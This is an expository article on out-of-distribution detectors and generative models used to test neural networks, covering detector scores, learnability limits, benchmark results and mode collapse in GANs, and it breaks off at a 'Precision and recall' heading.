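# Out-of-distribution detectors and generative models: what each can do with a data distribution, and why testing needs both

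## What does it mean for an input to come from the data distribution?

A neural network learns from examples, and its developers expect it to work on inputs that resemble those examples. Two kinds of machine-learning model give "resemble" a concrete meaning. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector predicts whether an input belongs with the training data, and engineers use it to stop a deployed network from acting on inputs it never learned to handle. A generative model produces new inputs that should look as if they came from the same source as the training data, and engineers use it to make images, text, sound and molecules. Testers can use both, because they need inputs on which the network might fail and a reason to think that a failure on those inputs matters.

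Even very small systems raise the question of which failures matter. MNIST is a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on it to name the digit in each image. The network misread 1.69% of the test digits, about 170 images. They also fed it random noise, which looks like television static. The network has one output for each digit and none for "no digit here", so it named a digit every time. It gave that digit an average probability of 91% when the pixels followed a bell curve and 83% when every pixel value was equally likely. On the real digits it misread, the average was 86%. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports a similar result for another ordinary MNIST network, whose confidence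 on most random images was between 0.9 and 1.0.

The 170 misread digits are clearly faults. It is harder to say whether reading static as an 8 is a fault, because static has no correct digit. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (2021), Toledo, Shriver and colleagues argue that a network approximates a partial function, defined only on the data distribution. They treat its output on any other input as undefined, and a "fault" found there as a false report that wastes the time of whoever has to investigate and fix it. A camera that breaks in service may still send static to its network, so somebody has to plan for that case, but it isn't evidence that the network reads digits badly. This view seems right for testing, but it depends heavily on what "on the data distribution" means.

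### Distribution, support and density

The data distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are assumed to be drawn independently. It assigns a probability to every set of inputs, such as the set of images of sevens or the set of images with a white pixel in the top left corner. Developers usually also assume that the inputs a system meets in use will come from the same distribution. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption and points out that all types of input can appear in practice. Nobody can write down the distribution of handwritten digits. It stands for the whole process that produced the images, in which particular people wrote with particular pens and someone scanned and scaled the results in a particular way.

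The support of a data distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. For images, the support is a tiny part of the input space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and nearly every combination of pixel values looks like static. According to Toledo and colleagues, the share of the full input space that the data distribution occupies is approximately zero.

A density describes how probability is spread over the support. Its integral over any region gives the probability of that region, so a high value means that a lot of probability lies close by. The value at a point is not itself a probability (it can be larger than 1), and it depends on the coordinates. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, gives the rule: under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, the new density is the old one times a factor for how much the change squeezes or stretches space around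 the point. Suppose the brightness of a single pixel is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we store the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 5 at the value representing brightness 0.1 and about 0.56 at the value representing brightness 0.9. The pixels and the probability of every set of them are unchanged, yet the dark value now has nine times the density of the bright one. Anyone who uses density to measure how normal an input is therefore relies on a choice of coordinates, perhaps without realizing it.

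### Why a sample never fixes the distribution

A developer has only a finite sample from which to estimate the data distribution. Statisticians often measure the error of such an estimate by its total variation distance from the true distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set. This distance ranges from 0 to 1.

The crudest estimate of the data distribution assigns equal probability to each training example and zero to everything else. If no single point has positive probability under the true distribution, this estimate is as wrong as possible, because it assigns probability 1 to the set of training examples, whose true probability is 0.

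Cleverer estimates do better in many cases, but Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, prove that for any method of estimation there is some distribution on which the error stays at 1/4 or more at every sample size. The idea of the proof is to consider a source that emits endless strings of zeros and ones. Some positions are always zero, a fair coin fills each of the others, and the method isn't told which are which. A position that has shown a one must be a coin position. A position that has shown only zeros in n strings may be fixed, or it may be a coin that came up zero n times in a row, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. That is unlikely for any one position, but there are infinitely many positions, so the method is certain to be wrong about some of them. One mistake is enough, because the true probability of a zero at that position is either 1 or 1/2, and an estimate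 on the wrong side of 3/4 is off by at least 1/4.

That source is artificial, and Devroye and Györfi also prove that if the distribution has a density, a histogram converges to it as the sample grows, whatever the density looks like, provided that the cells shrink slowly enough that their number stays small relative to the number of examples. This doesn't help much with images. Splitting each MNIST pixel's range just once, into dark and light, already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with more than 200 digits, for only 60,000 examples. And if the support has no volume in pixel space, as the estimate of "approximately zero" at least suggests, the distribution has no density there for the histogram to converge to.

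A sample can justify a claim about its density in one direction. Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) shows that a statistician can say with 95% confidence that a density has at least three peaks, but generally can't put an upper limit on the number, because a further peak may be too small for the sample to reveal. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) use a more lenient standard than Donoho's for deciding a question from data, and find that even whether a density has bounded support is "not discernible".

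A tester can't always tell from the training set whether an input belongs to the distribution. Suppose one handwritten digit in 100,000 is a seven with a bar through its stem. A random training set of 60,000 digits will contain no such seven about 55% of the time, and then nothing in it shows that crossed sevens belong to the distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call the boundary of the in-distribution domain fuzzy and hold that only the training data are unambiguously inside it. Researchers get around this by the sensible convention of counting a dataset's test split as in-distribution.

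### Two kinds of model, four operations

Nobody has direct access to the data distribution, so people build models of it. Toledo and colleagues, whose method places a generative model in front of the network under test, sort these models into two types. Out-of-distribution detectors determine whether a point lies on the data distribution but generally cannot produce new data from it. Generative models are built to produce unseen samples. This division is useful, but "modelling the distribution" covers four different operations, which are easier to distinguish in a toy example than in images.

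We can write down a uniform distribution on a ring exactly, unlike the distribution of digits. In this example, the ring lies between radius 0.95 and radius 1.05, inside a square of side 4, and both are centred on the origin. The ring has area π(1.05² − 0.95²), about 0.628, and the square has area 16, so the ring fills about 3.9% of the square.

*Deciding membership* takes one inequality. A point (x, y) is in-distribution if |√(x² + y²) − 1| ≤ 0.05. The detector only checks this inequality, so it returns yes or no for any point but does not generate points.

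*Evaluating the density* means returning a number, which is 1/0.628 (about 1.59) on the ring and 0 off it. For uniform data, this adds nothing to a yes-or-no answer, but for most data it also ranks points against each other. Turning that ranking into a yes or no requires choosing a threshold. In many dimensions, even a good threshold can mislead, because the region where nearly all samples fall (the typical set) can exclude the points of highest density.

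*Drawing a sample* requires a different program, one that picks a random angle and a radius between 0.95 and 1.05, then outputs the point. If every radius is equally likely, the density is about 10% higher at the inner edge than at the outer edge, because the same number of points is spread around a shorter circle. The correct method draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the radius to √(0.9025 + 0.2u). The first method would still pass any membership test, because every point it produces lies on the ring. Checking one point at a time can't reveal that the frequencies are wrong.

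*Drawing a sample that meets a condition* can be easy or slow, depending on the condition. To get points on the right half of the ring, it is enough to restrict the angle. To get points with x greater than 1.04, the obvious method is to keep drawing and discard the points that fail, which yields about one usable point in 325 draws. Tewari describes the general form as a conditional generative model, written p(x|c), where c might be a text prompt and x an image. A tester's condition is usually "the network under test gets this wrong", which can't be given to a sampler as a range of angles.

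A model may be able to do some of these operations and not others. Tewari treats density estimation and generation as separate learning tasks. One example Tewari gives is the generative adversarial network, which produces samples but offers no way to compute their density.

### In-distribution, valid and correctly labelled

For a point on the ring, the only question is whether it belongs to the distribution. A real test input has two other properties that people easily confuse with membership in the distribution. The first is validity, which means that the network under test is meant to handle the input, and this depends on what the system is for. The second is whether the input has the label the tester expects, which matters because a tester normally declares a failure when the network's answer differs from that label.

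Take a digit reader whose training images all came from people who never cross their sevens. Show it a crossed seven, perfectly legible. The image is out-of-distribution. It is also valid, if the system has to read forms from countries where people write sevens that way, and its label is still 7. A network that reads it as a 4 has a real fault, and a tester who discards every out-of-distribution input will never see it. The properties come apart in other ways too:

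| Input to the digit reader | In-distribution | Valid | Has the expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary seven | yes | yes | yes |
| A legible crossed seven, a style absent from the source of the data | no | yes | yes |
| A four that a test program has altered until its top closed, still on file as "4" | yes | yes | no, it is now a nine |
| An illegible scrawl of a kind that the training data contain | yes | no | no one can tell |
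| Television static | no | no | no correct label exists |

The altered four is the most misleading case. The network correctly answers "9", but the test program records a failure because the image is still labeled "4". No out-of-distribution detector will catch this mistake, because the image looks like an ordinary nine.

Researchers call one of these differences *covariate shift*, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between input and label stays the same. The crossed seven is an example. Another, *semantic shift*, is a change in content, such as a letter shown to the digit reader. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most work on detection targets semantic shift, though some researchers want detectors to reject covariate shift as well. It leaves the meaning of "distribution"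 to be decided for each application. So two detectors can give different answers for the crossed seven and both work as intended. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that confusing them may lead people to believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

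Often there is no clear boundary between inputs that come from the data distribution and inputs that don't. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At the first step the images already look plainly different from the training data, but the network still classifies most of them correctly. By the last step some are so washed out that the researchers ask whether one of them still shows a dog. Leaving the distribution is different from ceasing to be a valid image, and the accuracy figures don't show when either happened.

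Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor for a running system should instead target the set of inputs on which the particular network is correct, which they call its scope. The scope can exclude in-distribution images, such as the 170 misread digits, and include a brightened photograph. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether an image is plausible for the system's intended operating environment, whether the network's outputs look statistically unusual, and whether the network has internally picked up the features that its prediction depends on. Plausibility for the operating environment comes closest to validity, and engineers specify the limits of that environment. A model trained on a finite set of images can only approximate that specification, and only to the extent that the images reflect it.

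## What can an out-of-distribution detector decide?

An out-of-distribution detector reduces an input x to one number, its score S(x), and compares the score with a threshold λ. It accepts x as in-distribution if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, *One Model, Many Behaviors*, 2026). Engineers can set λ from in-distribution data alone, by scoring examples kept out of training and choosing λ so that most of them pass. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) gives 95% as an example. At that setting, the detector rejects about one in-distribution input in twenty, however good its scoring method is.

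Many current detectors are "post-hoc", meaning they use numbers from an already trained classifier without changing it. They differ in which numbers they use.

### How detectors compute the score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

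In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline called maximum softmax probability (MSP), which scores an input by its largest class probability, p_k. On their MNIST network, MSP would on average rank Gaussian noise as more normal than the digits the network misclassified.

*CORE* (2026) describes the energy score, which uses the same logits, as the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j). Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits 6, 1 and 0. The largest softmax probability is 0.991 and the energy score is 6.01. For a second input, the logits are 2, −3 and −4, each lower by 4. The largest softmax probability is still 0.991, because it depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy score falls to 2.01. The energy score can therefore flag an input that doesn't closely resemble any class, even if it resembles one far more than the others.

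Distance-based detectors look one layer earlier, where the network represents an input as a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis method computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. If z is the feature vector of a new input, its score is

S(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

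The inverse covariance scales distance by the usual spread in each direction. If two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, a point 2 units from the class mean has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1 along the first feature and 4/0.25 = 16 along the second.

The nearest-neighbour method drops the class means. It scales every training feature vector to length 1 and stores it. For a new input, it scales the feature vector the same way and uses minus the distance to the k-th closest stored vector as the score. This lets the classes have any shape, but the method has to store many vectors.

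One-class methods need no class labels and no classifier. They draw a boundary around the training data directly. A simple version finds the smallest ball that contains most of the n training examples, by choosing a centre c and a radius R that minimise

R² + (1/νn) Σ_i max(0, ‖φ(x_i) − c‖² − R²)

Here φ is some transformation of the input, and ν limits the share of training examples that may fall outside the ball. The score is R² − ‖φ(x) − c‖², with a threshold of 0. The choice of φ matters a great deal. On the ring from the previous section, a ball in the original coordinates is a disc of radius 1.05, and the ring fills only 18% of it. If φ(x, y) = x² + y² instead, the "ball" is the interval from 0.9025 to 1.1025, which is exactly the ring. (Other detectors use a generative model's density or its reconstruction error as the score.)

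### How researchers measure a detector

Researchers test a detector by scoring two datasets, one they count as in-distribution and one they count as outside. They usually summarize the results with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outside input, with ties counting half. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

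The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of outside inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. "Positive" here means in-distribution, so a false positive is an outside input that the detector accepts, and a lower FPR95 is better.

A detector can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR95. If the scores of in-distribution and outside inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 90% corresponds to an FPR95 of about 43%. How common outside inputs are also matters in use, but neither figure depends on it. If one input in a hundred comes from outside, the detector at its FPR95 threshold rejects about 5 of every 99 in-distribution inputs and 57% of the outside inputs, so about nine in ten rejected inputs are in-distribution.

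### Why a detector needs an assumption about the outside

The training data contain no information about what other inputs might appear. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) point out that recognising anomalies from unlabelled normal examples alone requires an assumption about anomalies. They adopt the common assumption that anomalies are "not concentrated", and make it precise with a reference measure µ, a known distribution over the whole input space. If Q is the data distribution, its density h(x) relative to µ is the ratio of the probability Q puts near x to the probability µ puts there. An input is anomalous if h(x) is at or below some level ρ.

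For the ring, let µ be uniform on the surrounding square. Then h is 16/0.628, about 25.5, on the ring and 0 elsewhere, so any ρ between 0 and 25.5 picks out exactly the ring.

Steinwart and colleagues then turn the task into ordinary classification. Toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability s = 1/(1 + ρ). On heads, draw a real example and label it "inside". On tails, draw an artificial example from µ and label it "outside". By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example at x carries the label "inside" is

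P(inside | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s, which is ρ. So the best possible classifier for separating real from artificial examples is also the best possible detector at level ρ. Engineers were already training detectors on artificial outliers as a rule of thumb, and this result shows when doing so is justified. It also gives them an error rate they can estimate from test data. Steinwart and colleagues know of no method with guaranteed accuracy for estimating the error in the accepted region directly from in-distribution test examples, and strongly believe that none can exist.

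The drawback is that someone has to choose µ. Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular density methods implicitly take it to be uniform. What counts as uniform depends on the coordinates, as with the pixel stored as brightness or as its square. Once µ is fixed, h no longer depends on the coordinates, but µ still has to be a sensible guess about what out-of-distribution data looks like. For MNIST, samples from a uniform µ are static. A classifier can learn to separate digits from static perfectly without training on any artificial example near a digit, and might then accept every letter of the alphabet.

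### When no algorithm can learn to detect

A better method still needs an assumption. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this limit in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only in-distribution examples, approaches the best available rule as the number of examples grows, with the same guaranteed rate for every combination of inside and outside distributions under consideration.

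Suppose inside inputs are uniform on [0, 1], outside inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1.5], and the two are equally common. Half of each kind falls between 0.5 and 1, where the two densities are equal, so an input's value there does not indicate which kind it is. Every rule gets half of these inputs wrong, and therefore at least 25% of all inputs, even with perfect knowledge of both distributions.

Learning can still be possible when the minimum error is high, since the algorithm only has to match the best rule. But the best rule depends on what share of inputs come from outside the distribution. If 1% do, the best rule accepts everything from 0 to 1 and errs on 0.5% of inputs, while rejecting the overlap would raise the error to 49.5%. If 99% do, the two error rates swap, and rejecting the overlap is better. The training examples look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from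 them which rule to return.

Fang and colleagues express this as a condition. If α is the share of outside inputs, detection is learnable with α unknown only if the lowest error on the mixture equals (1 − α) times the lowest error on inside inputs alone plus α times the lowest error on outside inputs alone. In the example, "accept everything" makes no errors on inside inputs and "reject everything" makes none on outside inputs, so the weighted sum is 0. The condition fails because the lowest error on the mixture at α = ½ is 0.25.

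AUROC does not depend on α, but it has a similar problem when the outside distribution is unknown. The best ranking against outside data on [0.5, 1.5] puts the lower half of [0, 1] above the upper half, and the best ranking against outside data on [−0.5, 0.5] does the reverse. Each reaches an AUROC of 87.5% in its own case, but no single ranking can average more than 75% over the two outside distributions, and inside examples don't show which one the detector will face.

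Even when inputs and outside data never overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, detection is unlearnable for families of rules of limited flexibility, which usually include neural networks of a fixed size. Outside inputs may fall in any gap left by the training sample. Detection does become learnable for suitable network-based rules if there is no overlap and only finitely many inputs exist, but this result is of little practical use for images. An algorithm could accept the images it has seen and reject the rest, but it would need to have seen nearly all the images the distribution can produce, and there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST-sized images with 256 grey levels.

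Fang and colleagues don't expect a universal detector, but their positive results cover cases where one rule can be nearly optimal for inside data and for all the outside data in question, such as images that differ clearly in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that does not require one rate for all cases. An engineer who relies on this weaker guarantee may not know in advance how many examples are enough.

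### Results on near and far data

Benchmarks divide outside data into "near" sets, which resemble the in-distribution data, and "far" sets, which clearly differ from it. In OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, the near sets for ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) are SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain other classes of object. The far sets include Textures, which contains photographs of surfaces and patterns.

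*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for MSP and a later method, SCALE, on the same ImageNet classifier. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector based on a vision-language model, a network trained on images paired with text.

| In-distribution data | Outside data | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
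| ImageNet | SSB-hard (near) | MSP | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard (near) | SCALE | 77.4% | 67.7% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | vision-language | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | vision-language | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | vision-language | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST (far) | vision-language | 99.97% | 0.01% |

On the near set in the table, SCALE improves on MSP, which dates from 2016, by only about five points of AUROC. The vision-language detector almost never accepts a handwritten digit as a CIFAR-100 photograph, but at the usual threshold it accepts three fifths of the CIFAR-10 images. Test inputs made by slightly modifying valid ones are much closer to the near case.

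The ranking of detectors also changes from one classifier to another. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training. The type of outside data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and classifier explained another 21%, more than the choice of detector or classifier alone. SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. It did best on the classifier with standard training and worse on many of the others.

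Classifier confidence can reveal some near inputs but not others. It is low for a near input that falls between two classes and high for one that falls well inside a class. Researchers disagree about which kind of score suits near data, but this difference makes their claims compatible. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) credits confidence with finding near inputs and distance with finding far ones, while *CORE* warns that confidence can't reveal a near input that the classifier labels confidently.

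Outside image recognition, the results can be much worse. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on the prediction of material properties in 264 settings. Every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance (0.5). Choosing the best distance-based detector for each setting in hindsight raised the average AUROC to only 0.553.

Some scores also reflect mistakes in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "outside" set contained a class from the training data. A protocol change that addressed this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

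### Do the common methods answer the wrong questions?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores won't fix the main problem. Confidence methods measure uncertainty about which label to assign, while distance methods measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that would show this unless they also help it separate its classes.

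In their simplest experiment, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

Confidence is an unreliable signal because it can be low on in-distribution inputs and high on out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. A classifier should have low confidence on them, even though they come from its training distribution. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images from new classes, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident on pictures of striped patterns as on real ImageNet images. Across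 14 models and three outside datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The problem also occurs with text. For a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, at least 95% of the examples from a dataset of image captions passed as in-distribution.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure the error that no method could remove by training an "oracle", a linear classifier with access to both inside and outside features. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on images from new classes was more than five points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. They also found that keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the useful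 directions depended on the outside dataset, and those that helped with one made others harder to detect.

A detector trained with examples of outside data can still fail on outside data unlike those examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as outside but failed on hamsters and mice. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured the same weakness on a larger scale. They fitted a linear detector to a classifier's features using outside examples, then tested it on new images from an outside dataset used in the fitting and on an outside dataset it had never seen. On ImageNet, the AUROC fell from 98.9% on the familiar dataset to 91.7% on the unseen one. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of a score that used no outside data.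 The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Tuning a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation set did not inflate the results in this way.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* supports the critique and reports a similar gap between oracles and ordinary detectors on other data. Measurements by Krumpl and colleagues suggest a limit to the critique. MSP separated outside images from correctly classified ImageNet images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7% in both cases. So mistaking misclassified inputs for outside ones is a serious fault of confidence scores in particular, and some feature-based scores largely avoid it. This is a strong reason not to filter test inputs by the confidence of the network under test, since that would discard many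 of the valid inputs it gets wrong.

Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the ratio p(x | outside) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of the in-distribution data. The ratio is the inverse of Steinwart and colleagues' h, with the outside distribution as the reference measure. So even a detector that estimates this probability needs an assumption about the outside distribution. Li and colleagues show that common detectors rely on poor and often unstated assumptions about it, but they don't show that these detectors are useless where the assumptions roughly hold, as they seem to for most far data.

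### What the score leaves out

A detector only scores inputs, so someone who wants a new in-distribution digit has to get candidates from another source. A program can search for inputs with high scores, but it may return inputs that the detector wrongly accepts.

The detector also scores one input at a time, so its scores can't show how much of the distribution a test set covers. A thousand copies of the same ordinary seven would pass as easily as a thousand varied digits. On the ring, a tester could draw every test point from one degree of arc, and the detector would accept them all while the other 359 degrees went untested. Keeping only the inputs with the highest scores could reduce coverage further, because it would favour the most typical examples.

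A detector often rejects an input without providing a useful reason. Static, a letter and a legible crossed seven may all score below the threshold, but a tester would want to discard the static and keep the seven. Distance methods provide a little more information. The nearest-neighbour method can return the training image closest to the rejected input, and the Mahalanobis method can identify the nearest class and the feature directions that contributed most to the distance. But a person still has to look at the crossed seven to see that only its bar is unusual.

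## What can a generative model produce, and what does it miss?

A generative model can produce new inputs, which a detector can't. Engineers train it on examples, then run it with new random numbers each time they want a new sample. Tewari sorts today's deep generative models into five families, which differ in how they turn random numbers into data and in whether they can also compute the probability density at a point.

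### The five families

An *autoregressive* model builds a sample one element at a time. For an MNIST image, it draws the first pixel, then the second from a distribution that depends on the first, and so on through all 784. The product of these conditional probabilities is the exact probability of the whole image, so engineers can train the model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting it to give the training examples as high a probability as possible. Virtually all large language models work this way, with pieces of words in place of pixels. Sample quality can degrade as the sample grows, because the model always continues real sequences during training but continues its own output in use.

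A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) starts from a latent vector z, a list of random numbers that usually follow a bell curve. A network called the decoder turns z into an image, and the model adds random noise. The probability of an image x is an average over every z that could have produced it, which is too hard to compute for a large network. A second network, the encoder, takes x and estimates which values of z probably produced it. This estimate, q(z|x), gives a lower bound on log p(x), and training raises the bound. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The gap between the bound and log p(x) is the KL divergence between q(z|x) and the true distribution of z given x.

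A *normalizing flow* also transforms a random vector z, but every layer of the network is invertible, so the network can run backwards from an image to the one vector that produces it. The change-of-variables formula then gives the image's exact density under the model. Because the network is invertible, z needs as many numbers as the data, and the network can stretch space but not tear it. A flow that starts from a round cloud of points in the plane can't make a ring without either leaving a gap in it or putting some probability in the hole.

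A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns z into an image, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. Training alternates between updating D to distinguish real images from generated ones and updating G to fool D. It never computes a density. If D could be any function, the best choice would be p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_G(x)). This is the classifier of Steinwart and colleagues when a fair coin decides whether each example is real or artificial and the generator supplies the artificial ones.

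A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε. Their weights depend on a number ᾱ_t, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, the image has weight 0.5 and the noise 0.87. The network predicts the noise from the mixture, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps. The squared error is a simplified form of a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but computing the density itself is usually intractable.

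| Family | How it makes a sample | What training optimises | Central formula | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Draws each element given the earlier ones | Likelihood | p(x) = ∏_t p(x_t ∣ x_1, …, x_{t−1}) | Exact |
| VAE | Decodes a random latent vector and adds noise | Lower bound on the likelihood | log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x∣z)] − KL(q(z∣x) ‖ p(z)) | Lower bound |
| Normalizing flow | Sends a random vector through an invertible network f | Likelihood | p(x) = p_z(f⁻¹(x)) · ∣det Df⁻¹(x)∣ | Exact |
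| GAN | Sends a random vector through the generator | Contest between generator and discriminator | min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] | None |
| Diffusion | Removes noise step by step | Squared error of the predicted noise | x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε; loss E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² | Lower bound |

### Why good samples are weak evidence

A program that outputs stored training digits at random produces perfectly realistic handwriting every time, though it is the crudest estimate of the data distribution. Researchers usually rule out such copying by comparing generated images with the nearest training images. They also move gradually from one latent vector to another and check that the images in between are realistic and new. Arora and Zhang (2017) point out in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* that a model can pass both checks and still produce only a small part of the variety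 in the data. This failure, called *mode collapse*, is a particular problem for GANs.

For example, suppose the ten digits are equally common in the data, and a generator draws nine of them perfectly but never draws a seven. Each of the nine has probability 1/10 in the data and 1/9 in the generator's output, so even the best possible discriminator gives every generated image a 47% chance of being real, compared with 50% for a perfect generator. The discriminator classifies every seven as real, but the generator's part of the objective only involves generated images, so it doesn't directly penalise leaving out sevens.

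Maximum likelihood penalizes this omission much more heavily. If a model gives even one training seven a probability of zero, the log-likelihood of the whole training set is minus infinity. But rare cases still have little effect on the average log-likelihood. A model that makes crossed sevens ten times too rare loses 2.3 units of log-likelihood on each one in the training data. If they make up one digit in 100,000, the average falls by only 0.00002. A style that is missing from the training set has no effect on the average.

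Arora and Zhang cite a theoretical result that a GAN's generator can come within ε of the best value of the objective while producing only about n log n / ε² different images, where n is the size of the discriminator. These images need not be copies of training examples. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) finds that training with an encoder doesn't remove this lack of diversity.

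### The birthday-paradox test

In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. The same calculation can estimate how many different images a generator can produce. A batch of s samples contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and if the generator can produce N images, all equally likely, each pair matches with probability 1/N. The chance of at least one duplicate is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N), which reaches one half when s is about 1.2√N. So if batches of s images often contain a duplicate, the generator can probably produce no more than roughly s² different images.

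Generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. A program picked the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person decided whether any pair showed the same image. They tested several GANs on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With a standard design called DCGAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that DCGAN can produce fewer than 160,000 different faces, which is less variety than the training set has. A design that also trains an encoder needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about a million different faces.

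On CIFAR-10, Arora and Zhang tested a GAN that generates images of a requested class. Duplicates became likely in batches of 500 for aeroplanes and ships, but in batches of only 50 for cars and frogs. This suggests that the GAN can produce about 2,500 different cars, while the dataset has 6,000. The duplicates they checked did not resemble any training image, so the GAN was producing too little variety rather than copying. In another experiment, which they call crude, the variety of DCGAN's output grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, roughly as the theory predicts.

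The test can mislead when some images are much more likely than others. If a generator produces one particular image 10% of the time and never repeats any other, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate about 61% of the time, so the test would give a support of about 400. Arora and Zhang reply that such a concentration is itself a failure. The test was also hard to apply to VAEs, because the faces they generated were too blurry for a person to tell whether two were the same.

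More seriously for a tester, the estimate doesn't show which images are missing. The generator that never draws a seven could produce billions of different images of the other digits and pass easily.

In general, we can't tell from samples whether a generator matches its target, even when we know the target exactly. *Lecture 10* (Daskalakis, Xia and colleagues, 2018) considers a target in which each of n pixels is black or white with equal probability. Distinguishing it from every distribution at total variation distance ε or more takes on the order of 2^(n/2)/ε² samples. For 784 pixels, 2^(n/2) is about 10¹¹⁸. Structural assumptions, such as limits on how the pixels depend on each other, can greatly reduce the number of samples, but nobody knows which assumptions suit real images. Practical measures therefore compare much coarser properties of the two distributions.

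### Precision and recall

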